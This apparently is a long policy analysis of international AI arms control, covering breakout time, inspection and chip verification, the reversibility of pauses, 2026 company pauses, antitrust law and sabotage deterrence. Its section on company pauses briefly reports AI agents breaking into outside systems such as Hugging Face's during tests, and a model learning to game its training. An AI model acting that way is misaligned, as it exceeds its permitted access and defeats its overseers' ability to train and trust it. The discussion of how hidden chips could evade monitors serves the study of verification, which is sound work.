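The second difference is that algorithms improve, so a fixed limit on hardware protects less over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to lower its limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two years. After three years a single H100 would be too many, and ordinary consumer computers would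 eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress.

For this reason the draft bans some AI research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the chip limits meaningful. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Research methods are harder to contain than centrifuges, because one researcher can publish a method or memorize it and take it to another country. Iran's case suggests that no agreement could remove that knowledge once it had spread.

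### How fast is AI speeding up its own development?

The best-known evidence from 2026 comes from AI companies' own reports. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

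Neither claim measures how much faster the next model will arrive. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised it. At OpenAI people still chose the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human help. If a quarter of a laboratory's work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about a third faster. The gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the remaining work and makes it easier to try things nobody would otherwise have tried. The rapid rise in Anthropic's figure matters more for an agreement than its level, because an estimate of breakout time made in February might have been out of date by August.

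Estimates of software efficiency are also uncertain, and the threefold yearly gain is a central estimate. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That range corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. After one year of such progress, the hidden cluster in the example would need 9 to 26 months.

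Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question whether these gains apply equally to everyone. Their small-scale tests and survey of other work could explain less than a hundredfold of the estimated 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. They could explain part of the remainder, and they attribute most of that part to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the scale of training. If they are right, a cheater with a small cluster would gain less from leaked methods than the average suggests, and the limit on unmonitored chips could fall more slowly.

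### A margin for error

A proposal published online in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, deals with this uncertainty by asking for more time. It would limit AI development to a level that leaves a skilled and well-funded team at least two to three years from dangerous capability, defined as AI that can improve itself without human help or that enables biological attacks on people. Its author wants to be confident of one real year of warning, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

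The limit would also change. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the supervising authority could order developers to destroy the most capable permitted model and return to the previous one. It could also reduce the number of chips any one organisation may hold, since breakout takes longer with fewer chips, whatever the starting point.

The author thinks self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, and so suggests destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models. But nobody can recall models whose weights are already public, and the author estimates that the best of these are six to eight months behind the leaders. Destroying the leading models would therefore lengthen breakout time to between 18 and 32 months if a cheater could keep up today's pace. Guaranteeing two to three years would also require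 strict limits on chips.

The models the author names are American, so Washington would give up a lead that Beijing does not have, in return for earlier warning if Beijing cheated. Giving up that lead would be a convincing signal of restraint, but it would be unattractive to an American president for the same reasons. It would be safe only if inspectors could find hidden chips in the extra time this provided.

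## When inspection reveals too much

A long breakout time protects a state only if it can see what its rival is doing, and much of that is visible only from inside the rival's territory. But Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the openness needed to catch cheating may also show the inspecting state how to attack the state it inspects. Two rivals can therefore both want an agreement and still be unable to make one.

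### Two requirements that can conflict

Coe and Vaynman note that the world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and that rivals could often reach the same settlement for less by limiting their weapons together. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. But a state can show that it is complying by opening its territory, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely do.

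In their model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** the monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating does not pay.
- **Security:** what the monitoring state learns must not make it prefer attacking, or arming itself, to keeping the agreement.

A simplified example shows how detecting cheating can conflict with preventing an attack. Suppose undetected cheating is worth 30 to the arming state and being caught is worth −20. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 60%. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 to the monitoring state. With only satellites and spies, that state would detect cheating 20% of the time, and attacking would be worth −20 to it. Inspections raise both the chance of detection and the value of attacking.

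| Effect of inspections | Detection needed | Most detection the inspected state can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each extra 10 points of detection makes an attack worth 5 more** | 60% | 80% | Agreement possible |
| **Each extra 10 points makes an attack worth 10 more** | 60% | 50% | No agreement |

If satellites and spies could already detect cheating 70% of the time, the states could make an agreement without inspections.

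Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, an agreement would always be possible, however fast the other side could arm. This is consistent with the breakout rule because they compare an agreement with a world in which the rival arms anyway. With perfect monitoring, a state would respond no more slowly than it would in that world. A state that had scrapped its own data centres would respond more slowly, so breakout time still matters in deciding how much to give up.

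### Why Iraq kept inspectors out

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but American intelligence could not supply it. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and outsiders learned of most of its biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Washington therefore needed very intrusive inspections.

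Washington was also helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also protected him. Almost every inspection Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

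Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That assumes Washington, which was already trying to remove Saddam, would have settled for disarmament. Their explanation of Iraq's conduct is more convincing than their claim about the war. It also matters for judging a rival's type, because a state may refuse inspections for fear of attack, so refusal is weak evidence that it is cheating.

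States can sometimes redesign inspections to reveal less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later agreed on narrower access. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged the arrangement good enough and signed the treaty in 1987.

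### The "dead zone"

The conflict between inspection and secrecy is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classify weapons technologies by whether outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and businesses use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals many other secrets when the technology is widely used.

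| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles from the 1970s) | Inspections reveal a lot, but states can often rely on their own intelligence (warships) |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | States need close inspections, which reveal little else (nuclear material) | "Dead zone" (anti-satellite and cyber weapons) |

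Iran and many other countries could accept inspectors in their uranium enrichment plants because a visit to such a plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

Space technology moved into the dead zone during the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. In three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989, Washington and Moscow failed to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the disclosures from inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

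Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement among the five technologies in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall there too. Five cases is a small sample, and bad political relations could also explain some of the failures. The prediction about AI extrapolates from data on weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but it is plausible because offices, laboratories and armies use the same chips and models.

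### What inspectors would have to see

An agreement to limit AI could require four kinds of checks, and each would disclose something different.

| Check | What it would establish | What else it could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting chips** | Whether a state has more computing power than it declared | The location of data centres, which an enemy could attack or sabotage |
| **Monitoring data-centre use** | Whether chips are training a large model | Customers, the scale of secret projects and sudden rises in military activity |
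| **Checking training runs** | Whether a run stayed within the limit and used permitted methods | Code, training data and valuable research methods |
| **Testing models** | Whether a model has forbidden abilities | How strong the model is, and weaknesses an enemy could exploit if the army uses it |

Counting chips reveals the least about how a state's AI works, but it also reveals little about what the chips are doing. Later checks reveal more about what a rival fears, but also more of what the inspected state most wants to hide.

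In a 2025 essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would not work for the most capable models. They expect that inspectors would need access to algorithms, training data and details of how a state uses its models, and that the harm to security would always outweigh the benefits. That conclusion depends on whether inspectors must see this information themselves or a machine could check it and report only the result, as the missile sensor did.

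### Which checks are ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which agreements states could verify now and which after five years of serious work. It deliberately makes the problem hard by assuming that developers could train large models across many small data centres, that software would improve quickly, and that treaties would have to cover the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies.

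| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of work? |
|---|---|---|
| **Share knowledge of AI risks** | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| **Share AI chips** | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| **Pool resources for a shared project** | Yes | Yes |
| **Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems** | No | Maybe |
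| **Regulate computation in data centres** | No | Yes |
| **Regulate AI-enabled weapons** | Very limited | Limited |

The fifth row matters most for restraint, because a limit on training restricts computation in data centres. Harack and colleagues propose installing simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in these centres. They also propose building a data centre, verified by both sides, where computers could check sensitive records without showing them to the rival. If this worked, it would remove much of the conflict between transparency and security, but each side would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the equipment or built spying tools into it.

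Ansari (2026) is less optimistic about timing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, he rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least mature. Cloud companies already keep records of chip use, power and network traffic for billing, but these records don't cover chips that a government runs itself. Software can identify AI training with about 95% accuracy in cooperative tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it against an operator trying to deceive it.

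A meter built into each chip could count operations without revealing the code. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters and another four years to put enough of them into use, or five and a half to eight years in total. The separate devices that Harack and colleagues propose might arrive sooner because they do not depend on replacing chips. But neither would be ready in time if self-improving AI is only one or two years away, as the September 2026 proposal for a longer breakout time assumes.

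Ansari thinks it is enough for inspectors to be able to detect tampering with the equipment, as in nuclear inspection. That is a more realistic standard than tamper-proof equipment, provided the other side can respond before the tamperer benefits.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Monitors in declared data centres cannot detect a model that a state trains somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They reviewed eight proposals and found that most attention had gone to monitored chips. They think finding hidden chips will be the first of the three to become impractical, as better software reduces the number of chips needed for a dangerous model.

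They estimate that facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents remain mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. A data centre of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. In one test, a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more of them. Researchers estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

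Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure comes from a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Deliberate concealment is a bigger problem, because they do not think anyone could rule out a state's secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Ownership records are also incomplete. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

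A state that could not rule out 100,000 hidden chips would have much less time to respond than the satellite estimate suggests. In the earlier example, that many chips cut the cheater's breakout time from four years to five months.

Better detection would mean more intrusion. Satellites need no permission, but aircraft need access to the other country's airspace, and monitoring electricity use requires help from its power companies. Inspectors might also have to interview researchers. As dangerous models require fewer chips, both sides will need to see more of each other's territory, and the security risk will rise. Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider this risk. They assess only what is technically possible, setting aside objections about sovereignty and the question of how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement.

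### Can governments count AI as they counted missiles?

Critics of AI treaties object that a missile is a separate object with a known destructive power, while AI is software that its owner can copy and improve. A limit on chips restricts only one ingredient of AI capability, so two states with equal numbers of chips could have very different models. Any fixed limit also protects less as software improves.

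Supporters reply that chips are physical objects and much easier to control than data or algorithms. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three firms supply the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. Counting new chips at these companies' factories would be one of the least revealing checks available, because inspectors would not have to enter anyone's data centre. It would not locate chips already sold, and Ansari warns that production is becoming less concentrated.

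A second reply is that missiles were not always easy to count. In 1964, American officials could not reliably distinguish Soviet missiles from space rockets, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. They asked for inspections, Moscow refused, and talks on a missile freeze failed. Both countries later put their missiles in underground silos, while space rockets continued to use open launch pads. The Americans could then tell the two apart and stopped asking for inspections in the 1970s talks.

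Vaynman and Volpe (2025) argue that governments could make similar choices about AI. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry digital marks or run on separate hardware and networks. This would make declared military systems easier to recognise, but members would still need audits because a cheater could leave the mark off. They also assume that the first state to build AGI would not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. If they are wrong, the incentive to cheat might be too strong for the cartel to hold.

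Vaynman and Volpe suggested in 2023 that, for technologies nobody can count, states should agree on how to behave instead of what to possess. Each side could then watch for the effects of a forbidden act without inspecting the other's systems, but it could respond only after the damage was done. This might be acceptable for a ban on cyberattacks against power grids, but it would not protect a state from a rival with a decisive strategic advantage.

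## Which kinds of AI restraint can be undone

Reversibility is how fully and how quickly a state can undo a step of restraint after it catches its rival cheating. The rival's speed matters as well as the state's own, because the rival may be restarting too. A state that needs a month to restart its AI programme is in danger if its rival needs a week, while one that needs a year is safe if its rival needs three years.

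A simple sum combines the two speeds:

rival's lead = time to notice and decide + state's time to reach the forbidden capability − rival's breakout time

The table applies the sum to invented cases. The last two reuse the hidden chips from the earlier breakout example, with a year to find them and six months to decide. They assume the state could then build the forbidden model in six months, because it would be working openly with far more chips than the cheater had hidden.

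| Case (times in months) | Notice and decide | State's own time | Rival's breakout time | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both paused, equally quick to restart** | 3 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| **State has also deleted its best model** | 3 | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| **Rival hides 10,000 chips** | 18 | 6 | 48 | None |
| **Rival hides 100,000 chips** | 18 | 6 | 5 | 19 |

Restraint that takes longer to undo is more believable, but it also leaves a state more exposed. A greedy state that can restart in a week gives up little by pretending to be peaceful, so a rival should learn little from its pause. If it had to destroy its best model, it would lose the months needed to train another, so fewer greedy states would pretend. But a frightened state that destroyed its best model would be just as far behind if its rival turned out to be greedy.

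The conflict is weaker when both sides take the slow step together. In the second row's example, if both deleted equivalent models, the rival would also need 18 months to rebuild, and its lead would fall back to three months. This works only if the two programmes are similarly strong, because a leader that deletes its best model gives up more than a follower does.

### Schelling's race to rebuild

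Restraint that is easy to reverse has its own danger. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) asked, as he had in Foreign Affairs in 1962, how deterrence would work after total disarmament. States that scrapped their bombs would keep the scientists and laboratories that made them. He wrote that asking whether such a country "has the bomb" really means asking how many weapons it could build and by what date. The United States needed about five years to build its first two. A country that had built them before might need a few weeks, and could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a kitchen freezer.

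If war then seemed likely, each government would have to assume that the others would rebuild, so it would rebuild too. The first to finish could bomb its enemy's laboratories, or threaten to do so unless the enemy stopped work and let inspectors in. Every former nuclear power would foresee this and keep rebuilding plans ready, with its rivals' facilities already marked as targets. Schelling concluded that "the urge to preempt would dominate," and he preferred much smaller arsenals to none.

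The first country to rebuild a bomb would gain a great deal, whereas a country whose missiles are safe in submarines gains nothing by firing first. Countries that could rebuild would therefore have a stronger incentive to move first, even if a few weeks leave more room for diplomacy than a missile's half-hour flight.

A world that had paused frontier AI development would resemble Schelling's disarmed world in some ways. Researchers would remember their methods, and the data centres would be large buildings at known addresses. But the great powers would still have their nuclear weapons, so the first to finish a stronger model would face an armed rival. The race to resume would be as dangerous as Schelling feared only if a short lead in AI could defeat those weapons, which Fearon doubts, or if leaders believed it could.

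AI is also worse because the means of restarting improve during the pause. Suppose a training run would take 12 months on the chips a state has when a two-year pause begins. If software efficiency triples every year, which is the central estimate, the same run would take about 40 days by the end of the pause. If the state also doubled its stock of chips each year, the run would take about 10 days. Under a ban that covered only training, everyone's breakout time would therefore shrink until both sides were close to Schelling's hair trigger.

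Those figures are probably too high for software, since a pause would also stop many of the large experiments that produce better methods. Still, they add to the case for limiting chips and research as well as training, as the MIRI draft does.

Schelling offered one remedy, a "rearmament agreement" under which all sides would build small deterrent forces together, using the inspections already in place. In an AI version, states would agree in advance that if one resumed the paused work, all would resume it at the same capped pace under the same monitors. This would remove most of the reward for starting early, if the monitors detected the restart quickly.

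He also objected to plans for storing warheads far from their missiles, because an enemy could disable the force by destroying the warheads, the missiles or the road between them. Similarly, if a state restrained its AI by locking its model weights in one vault, an attacker could prevent a restart by destroying that building.

### From pausing a run to publishing weights

The measures below run from the easiest to undo to the hardest. The times are rough estimates for a leading developer.

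| Measure | Time to undo | What the state does not get back |
|---|---|---|
| **Delaying a release** | Days | Revenue and customers |
| **Pausing a training run** | Days to weeks | The lost time |
| **Deleting weights** | Months | The cost of training again |
| **Capping chip purchases** | Months to years | Its place in suppliers' queues |
| **Dispersing a research team** | Months to years | People who have joined others |
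| **Selling chips to the rival** | Immediate for future sales, never for delivered chips | The work the rival does with them |
| **Publishing weights or methods** | Never | Any advantage they gave |

Delaying a model's release restrains a state less than other measures do, because the developer still has the model and can use it to write code for the next one, which is the use a rival has most reason to fear.

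A developer that deletes a model's weights can still train an equivalent model, because it keeps its data and experience. If training methods improved threefold in a year, doing so a year later would take only a third of the original computation. Outsiders also cannot rule out that someone kept a copy of the weights.

A cap on chip purchases puts the side that adopts it only slightly behind at first, but the gap widens every month as the rival's stock grows. Spending more money would not by itself close the gap quickly, because chip factories sell their output in advance and new data centres need power. Dispersing a research team also becomes harder to reverse with time. Researchers can return from a temporary assignment, but after two years many will have settled elsewhere, some perhaps with the rival.

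The last two measures give the rival something, as Britain and France did at Munich, so undoing them depends on the rival. In 2025, OpenAI said it was delaying the release of a model with public weights to run more safety tests, partly because it could not take the weights back, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*.

### How quickly OpenAI and Anthropic resumed

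Several company pauses in 2026 are evidence about the top of this ranking. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped much of its work on its newest models, including reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar steps the company took after its models broke into outside systems.

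| Company | What it paused or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, summer** | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| **OpenAI, summer** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
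| **Anthropic, from November** | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

In most of these cases, the time went to repairs rather than restarting. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company resumed the large run once new security requirements were in place, while still holding back some smaller experiments. Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. In February, Anthropic noticed one of its models learning to game its training, so it discarded three days of progress and continued from an earlier saved copy.

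Anthropic also tested a mild form of dispersal by moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer.

These restarts were fast partly because the pauses were short and incomplete. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a September commentary, notes that neither company stopped altogether and that both still released models they had already trained. Staff and chips stayed where they were. After a national pause of two or three years, a restart would probably take longer, even if better software shortened training.

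The September pause also shows how late outsiders can learn of a restart. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October. A government relying on public statements would have thought the pause was still in effect for 22 days after it ended, twice as long as the pause lasted.

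Anthropic's November decision was a larger sacrifice. The company paused the general release of new frontier models, moved the start of its next training run from November to January and accepted "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model for research on later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. It also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI help makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If so, a six-week delay gives up almost as much progress as a twelve-week delay would without that help.

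Beijing has little reason to find any of this reassuring. The companies were responding to the behaviour of their own models and could lift their rules whenever they chose. In an essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A pledge to pause is also easy to undo. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic weakened its earlier promise to stop training models it could not control.

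### Why American companies cannot easily pause together

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would change who leads without giving anyone time to think, and that it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American competition law may forbid developers from agreeing to slow down together.

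The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing products. Even if a court agrees to weigh the benefits, safety may not be a defence. The Supreme Court rejected that defence from an association of engineers, which had argued that competing on price would endanger the public.

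The features that make a pause dependable also help to prove an antitrust offence, which is Felstead's most awkward point for arms control. Companies would have to commit to the pause, notify one another, allow verification and accept penalties for cheating. Each of these steps would be evidence of an agreement between competitors, and a company that lost in court could owe three times the damage. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, but its pause is the easiest to reverse.

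In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, because the two together could shut out challengers (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety.

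Many of the officials and lawyers in this dispute agree that companies may share information about threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* does not extend this to coordinating the pace of development, and warns that official guidance would not stop private lawsuits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover agreements to coordinate pace.

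Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at defined levels of capability, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. A statute would also make American restraint harder to reverse, because repealing a law takes longer than changing a company's policy. Beijing would have more reason to believe in the pause, but Washington would be slower to respond to cheating. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the president suspend the law on evidence of a breach, though this would make the promise easier to abandon.

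### Combinations that are safe against either type

Breakout time and reversibility together determine how much a state risks by holding back.

| | State can resume quickly | State can resume only slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's breakout time is long** | Safe against either type | Safe only if sanctions or sabotage can stop the cheater in time |
| **Rival's breakout time is short** | Safe only if a short lead is not decisive | Exposed to a greedy rival |

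In the top left cell, the state can catch up before a cheating rival finishes. Being exploited (S) is then no worse than an ordinary race (P), so the trust threshold falls to zero and the state can hold back without knowing its rival's type.

Two rivals can both have this protection against secret cheating, but not against open cheating. If they are level and one openly restarts, it leads by however long the other takes to notice and decide to follow. A secret cheater can use only the few chips it can hide, while the other side can resume with all the chips it has declared. With the figures used earlier, a million declared chips would do in about two weeks the computation that would take 10,000 hidden chips four years.

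The safest arrangement is a verified limit on training that leaves chips in declared data centres and keeps research teams together, with a cap on new chips to stop breakout time from shrinking. It fails if a rival can hide 100,000 chips, or if a few weeks' lead after an open breach would be decisive. Because training could restart quickly, the arrangement also recreates some of the nervous world Schelling described, in which each side stands ready to race, so the rivals need an agreed way to resume together.

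A reversible arrangement is weak evidence of either side's intentions. A state that wants to show more can add a permanent step, but only if it could recover what it gives up within the rival's breakout time. Deleting a model that it could retrain in six months might meet this condition. Publishing the weights of its best model would not, because a greedy rival could use them at once.

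## Ways to guard against a rival while reassuring it

A verified, reversible limit on training would be safer than most forms of restraint, whatever type of rival a state faces. But the rival would have to agree to the limit, and much of the equipment for checking it does not exist yet. Strategists have therefore looked for policies that a state could adopt sooner, in some cases alone. Each relies on something other than trust, such as the threat of sabotage, the ability to survive a rival's success, or a lead that the state offers to give up.

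### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the best-known of these policies, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in 2025. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, perhaps by covertly spoiling a training run or, at the extreme, destroying a data centre. Neither side would have to trust the other, because each could stop the other's project.

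In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose that states tie threats of sabotage to especially dangerous activities, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. States would keep discussing which acts they would not tolerate, and would escalate in steps, starting with mild sabotage. They would also avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals saw it as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to bury, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. They expect rivals to be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and want rules that make this temptation less dangerous.

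A frightened rival could gain from this arrangement, because it could stop an American bid for dominance without winning the race. A greedy rival would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival would confirm its belligerent intentions if it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate. But a frightened state also has good reason to protect its data centres from a country that threatens to attack them, just as Saddam Hussein had reasons other than hidden weapons for keeping inspectors out of his palaces.

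Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr (2026) restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also prevent the strike. Since nobody would know when the critical moment had come, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and he fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

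The disagreement about feasibility is partly about how much damage is enough. It might take only a cyberattack to delay one training run, whereas destroying every site might take nuclear weapons. But an attacker relying on delays would have to keep causing them, and the victim would learn from each attempt.

### Can rivals see enough to make the threat work?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why it would be hard to know when to strike a rival. Spies can look for chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can bring a sudden advance without any visible construction. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, and a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies could report it. Rivals may also spread false information about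 their progress, and spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to steal from it.

A government could therefore attack a harmless project or fail to respond to a dangerous one. Washington might sabotage chips that China was stockpiling for a national cloud service, or miss a powerful new model design. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real dangers were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is close to dominance. If intelligence agencies spotted this 90% of the time but also raised an alarm in 10% of the years when the rival was harmless, about two in three alarms would be false.

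Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They note that most projections put months or years between an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid.

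That example is weaker than it looks, because everyone can see when a power grid fails, while a recursion would happen inside a laboratory. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line that triggers the response. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, also compares MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their policy works by prevention and doesn't require retaliation, or even that the victim know who attacked it. But a victim that can't identify an attacker may mistake an ordinary technical failure for sabotage and retaliate.

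Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison supports their claim that a state can delay a rival's project, but inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes of June 2025. MAIM depends on seeing a rival's programme, so an attack could work once and leave the attacker knowing less than before.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

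Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raise a further objection. A state that halted its AI development would lose its programme, essentially the same loss it would suffer from a successful attack, so it might as well continue. The objection is strong if the threat covers all advanced AI, but much weaker if a state that stays below the red line can keep a valuable programme without being attacked.

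*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) examines how threats, which convince an adversary that a state will fight if challenged, work alongside assurances, which convince it that the state will not attack if left alone. Threats are useful in most disputes, because both sides usually prefer a range of settlements to war and a threat can secure a better one. Assurances are necessary only when war would otherwise follow, either because the two sides place too little value on a compromise or because power is shifting. Competition in AI may involve such a shift in power, since a rival that gives way now may face larger demands later from a stronger state.

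A threat's influence on a rival depends on the difference between what happens if the rival defies it and what happens if the rival complies. Suppose the rival would lose 100 units of value from sabotage and gain 30 from crossing the red line. It complies only if crossing the line raises the chance of sabotage by more than 30 percentage points.

| Situation | Chance of sabotage if the rival defies | Chance if it complies | Rival's choice |
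|---|---|---|---|
| **Believable threat and assurance** | 80% | 10% | Complies |
| **Believable threat, weak assurance** | 80% | 60% | Defies |
| **Stronger state, weak assurance** | 95% | 70% | Defies |

In the last row, the state is more powerful and its threat more believable, but its rival still defies it because complying offers so little safety. In the first row, a greedy rival would comply if it valued crossing the line at 60, but not if it valued it at 80.

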